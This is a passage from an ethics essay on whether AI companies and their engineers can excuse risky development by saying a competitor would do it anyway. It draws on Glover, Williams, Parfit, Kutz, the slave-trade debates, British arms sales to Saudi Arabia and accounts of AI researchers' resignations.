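The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. One of his examples is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons and says that somebody else would do it otherwise. Glover judged actions mainly by their consequences, so he could not simply reply that the work is wrong. He asked whether the scientist's choice makes no difference at all or just a small one.

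He illustrated the small differences with a story. A hundred villagers each have a bowl of a hundred beans for lunch. A hundred armed bandits arrive, and each steals one villager's lunch. The next week, each bandit instead takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit claims to have harmed nobody, yet all the villagers go hungry again.

Glover answered the bandits' argument with his principle of divisibility. If it takes a hundred acts to cause a noticeable harm, each act causes a hundredth of it. In the second week, each bandit took a hundredth of a lunch from each of a hundred villagers. That adds up to one lunch, so he did as much harm as in the first week. A company can't excuse itself by saying that its model adds only slightly to a danger that many companies create.

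But the principle doesn't answer a replacement claim that is exactly true. If a bandit stays at home and another takes his place, the villagers lose the same number of beans, so there is no small difference to count. Glover looked for side effects in such cases. A scientist who publicly refuses a weapons job may lead others to refuse, and one who accepts it may make such work seem more respectable. These effects are often real but vary from case to case. If there are none, someone who cares only about consequences has to accept the excuse.

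### George's job

In 1973 Bernard Williams, another British philosopher, had used a similar job offer to argue that consequences are not all that matters. In his example, George has just earned a doctorate in chemistry. He is in poor health and has small children, and his wife's work to support them strains the family. An older chemist offers him a well-paid job in a laboratory that studies chemical and biological warfare. George says he opposes such research, and the chemist replies that if he refuses, the job will go to someone without his scruples, who will probably pursue the research more eagerly.

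If only the consequences matter, George should take the job, because his family would have money and the weapons would be developed more slowly. Williams thought George would probably still be right to refuse. He argued that people are specially responsible for what they do themselves, and that their deepest commitments are part of who they are. If George must give up those commitments whenever someone else's plans make that useful, then other people's plans determine how he lives. Williams called this an attack on George's integrity.

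Williams thought integrity could sometimes be outweighed. In his companion example, a captain is about to shoot twenty villagers but offers to free nineteen if a visitor, Jim, shoots one. Williams thought Jim should probably accept. The difference seems to be that Jim would certainly save nineteen people standing in front of him, while George would slow some research by an unknown amount.

Integrity gives people a reason to refuse work only if they already object to it. George's enthusiastic rival has no such objection, so this argument gives him no reason to turn the job down, even though he would do more harm than George. The argument therefore explains why a worried engineer might leave Marlow, but it cannot show that Marlow ought to stop.

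### Harm that people do together

Derek Parfit's argument in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) applies to people with or without scruples. He imagined two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either bullet would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. If we ask only what difference each of them made, neither harmed him, which is absurd. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if the act itself made no difference. The set includes only the acts of people who would all have had to act differently to prevent the harm, so a bystander is not to blame.

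Parfit's principle fits the earlier example of five companies whose models could each help a terrorist make the same weapon. It fits Marlow less well if the competitor is still waiting, because the competitor hasn't yet done anything that could belong to the set. But we don't usually need the principle for such cases. If a man poisons his uncle while a cousin waits with a second dose, the man has killed his uncle, and the cousin's plans are no defence. Similarly, if criminals use Marlow's model to attack a hospital, Marlow helped cause that attack, whatever the competitor would have done.

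Other philosophers hold people responsible for joining in. In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz discusses the Allied bombing of Dresden in February 1945. Thousands of airmen took part, and the city would have burned just as much without any one of them. Kutz argues that each airman was still accountable for what they did together because he intentionally took part in it. By this standard, a Marlow engineer shares responsibility for the release even if the company could have replaced her in a week. It is harder to say that Marlow shares responsibility for its competitor's releases, since the two companies have no common plan.

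Being responsible for taking part in a wrong does not always mean that a person should have stayed out. After the Rwandan genocide of 1994, aid workers fed refugees in camps that the killers largely controlled, and the killers took some of the food. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin argue that people can be complicit in a wrong and still be right to contribute, if contributing is the only way to do enough good. On this view, complicity is a reason not to contribute that the benefits have to outweigh, and it remains one even if someone else would contribute instead.

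### Taking a careless person's place

George's older colleague said that refusing the job would change nothing, and that accepting it would make things better because George would work more slowly than his rival. People at AI companies argue similarly that a careful developer should take the place a careless one would otherwise fill. This is a better defence than saying only that someone else would do it, since it offers a benefit to set against the wrong of taking part.

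The defence works only if someone else would otherwise take the job, and the newcomer would act better than that person and not speed up the work. Suppose an engineer is considering a job preparing Marlow's models for release. A careless engineer would leave each model with a 2 per cent chance of causing a serious accident, while she would leave it with a 1 per cent chance. Marlow releases one model a year, but would release none if it could not fill the job.

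| Situation | Yearly risk if she refuses | Yearly risk if she accepts |
|---|---|---|
| A careless engineer would certainly take the job | 2% | 1% |
| There is only an even chance that anyone else would take it | 1% | 1% |
| She turns out to be no more careful than the other candidate | 2% | 2% |
| She is so productive that Marlow releases three models a year | 2% | 3% |

She reduces the danger only in the first situation. In the last, she makes each model safer but still raises the total risk, because there are more models. This is a particular concern for talented people, because the skill that makes them good at safety work may also help the company move faster.

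She may also overestimate how much her own care can achieve. *The Debate on a Motion for the Abolition*, a record of the 1792 speeches, includes Wilberforce's account of a well-equipped slave ship whose captain a witness called a man of tenderness and humanity. The captives still fell sick and refused to eat, and some drowned themselves. Wilberforce accused another captain of flogging a girl of about fifteen so badly that she died within three days. A kind captain could prevent such cruelty, but most of the suffering came from enslaving people and shipping them across an ocean, which was what his employers paid him to do. Likewise, a careful engineer can correct a careless colleague's mistakes but can't remove a danger that comes from building the model at all.

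Fewer accidents do not always mean lower risk, either. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, imagine a climber who is certain to fall and asks for chalk at four feet up. The chalk will help her climb higher and therefore fall further. They argue that AI safety measures could similarly make the harm worse by postponing the first serious failure until the systems are more powerful. If they are right, a careful developer might do more harm than the careless one it replaced.

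The argument assumes that a serious failure is bound to happen, which is what safety researchers are trying to prevent. It also assumes that delay would make the failure worse, but researchers could use the extra time to learn how to limit the damage. Still, small failures such as the attack on Hugging Face can be useful warnings. A developer careful enough to prevent such incidents should therefore publish its near misses, because otherwise everyone else may become too confident.

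Even if a newcomer does reduce the danger, the people exposed to it may have a complaint. Some defenders of the slave trade said that Africans were better off for being taken away. Wilberforce called this false, and added that even if it were true it "would give you no right to take them against their will". A patient might similarly object that nobody asked her before exposing her hospital to Marlow's model. Her complaint is weaker than a captive's, because a slave trader seizes a particular person for his own use, whereas Marlow adds to a risk she would face from the competitor anyway. If an attack would be more likely without Marlow in the market, she would probably prefer Marlow to stay. But she might reasonably ask why Marlow offered her only a choice between its staying and its leaving.

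### Selling arms

Governments often defend arms exports by saying that if they don't sell, others will. Boris Johnson, then Britain's foreign secretary, made a careful version of this argument to Parliament in October 2016, when Saudi Arabia was bombing Yemen with the help of British aircraft and weapons. He said that if Britain stopped supplying the Saudis, other Western countries would quickly step in with fewer scruples, and Britain would lose its influence over the war.

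Others could have stepped in over several years, but probably not quickly. A modern air force depends for years on the companies that built its aircraft, because it needs their spare parts and engineers. This gives suppliers power, as Germany showed when it stopped most arms exports to Saudi Arabia after Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in October 2018. German companies make parts of the Typhoon fighter, so Britain could not go ahead with a planned sale of 48 Typhoons to the kingdom until Germany dropped its objection in January 2024. By then, Saudi Arabia had reportedly asked France about buying French fighters instead.

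Johnson's claim that Britain was more scrupulous than its rivals was also weakened by the government's failure to follow even its own export rules. Those rules forbade exports if there was a clear risk that the buyer would use them in serious violations of the laws of war. In June 2019 the Court of Appeal ruled that ministers had acted unlawfully by approving sales without assessing whether past Saudi-led air strikes had broken those laws.

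European countries have also tried to make the replacement claim less true. Under a code that EU governments adopted in 1998, a country that refuses an arms sale tells the others. If another member wants to approve essentially the same sale within three years, it must first consult the country that refused. It may still go ahead, and the code does not bind Russia or China. But it can't go ahead without the first country knowing, and a minister who says that others will sell can check whether other members have already refused.

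### Coxon and Hubinger

Jacob Coxon, a British mathematician, moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2026 because he thought it took safety more seriously. In a *Wall Street Journal* interview reprinted by To Vima, he said he found its safety efforts earnest but had come to think that no company could responsibly build AI that outperforms people at a wide range of tasks unless governments stepped in or the industry slowed down together. He resigned on 8 September after four months. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares, though he still had shares in OpenAI.

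Coxon thought his colleagues were relying on the careful-replacement defence. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'* reprints his resignation posts, in which he wrote that Anthropic's staff believe nobody else will act responsibly, "so they must do it themselves, despite the risk". He objected that such a gamble needs "extraordinary confidence that no better trajectories exist", though he did not deny that rivals would continue. He was optimistic that American companies could agree to slow down, and he asked other researchers whether they should keep working because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions.

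Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, replied publicly that Coxon was correct, but he did not resign. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. He added that the risk from present models was low and that he feared AI that improves itself.

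Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, presents the two men as reaching opposite verdicts on the argument that if Anthropic stops, less worried companies will take the lead. This may be right, but Hubinger's posts did not explain why he stayed. In an earlier comment, he called Anthropic "very good" and told readers to allow for the fact that he worked there. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic team leader, was more explicit about the industry. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports Marks's view that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

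The two men did different jobs, so both may have chosen well. Coxon worked on pretraining, which makes models more capable. Someone in that job has few chances to make a model safer, and if he is unusually good at it, more powerful models arrive sooner. The careful-replacement defence therefore gave him little reason to stay. Hubinger looks for ways to make models safe, and a less able successor might miss dangerous faults. His work also fits his convictions, so he does not face George's conflict. But his safety work may help Anthropic attract customers and investors and therefore build faster, and he would have to count that against staying.

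Coxon's departure probably did little to slow Anthropic, which can hire other pretraining researchers. His announcement had a much larger effect. It drew more than 115 million views within a day or so and prompted senior colleagues to say publicly how worried they were. Later resignations would probably get less attention. If only the most worried people leave, the company will also have fewer employees willing to object to a dangerous release. Someone thinking of resigning therefore has to consider whether many others would do the same and whether the company could replace them all.

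People inside a company may also misjudge its rivals. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its rivals, but that its staff sometimes seemed to have an "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pressing ahead. Someone who overestimates how reckless the rivals are will also overestimate the good that a careful person does by joining. Carlsmith was more tentative when he explained his own move to Anthropic. He thought it might be the best way for him to help, but he was not confident that it was the best place, and he thought the idea plausible enough to test. Someone who joins as a test should also decide what would make them leave.

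### When everyone has the same excuse

Suppose Marlow and four rivals are building a dangerous model, and each can truthfully say that stopping alone would be useless. If this excuses Marlow, it excuses all five companies. Then even if the model causes a disaster they could have prevented together, none of them has done anything wrong.

The same thing can happen inside each company. Every engineer can excuse her work by saying that another would take her place, but the others would do so only because they accept the same excuse. If they all rejected it, no engineer could truthfully say that she would be replaced.

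Not every company can escape this circle by being more careful. If Marlow's customers would move to its competitor and the competitor's customers would move to Marlow, the two companies cannot both be the more careful one. At least one of them is making the danger worse while believing that it is helping.

Pitt compared waiting for every nation to agree with standing on a riverbank until all the water has run past. He said Britain should give up the slave trade and also do its utmost to persuade other countries to do the same. A company that cannot reduce the danger by stopping alone has a similar duty to work to change that. It can announce the terms on which it would stop, let outsiders check whether it keeps to them, and support a law that binds it along with its rivals. If all five companies did this, they could stop together. A company that does none of this is using its rivals' conduct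 to excuse its own and giving them the same excuse.
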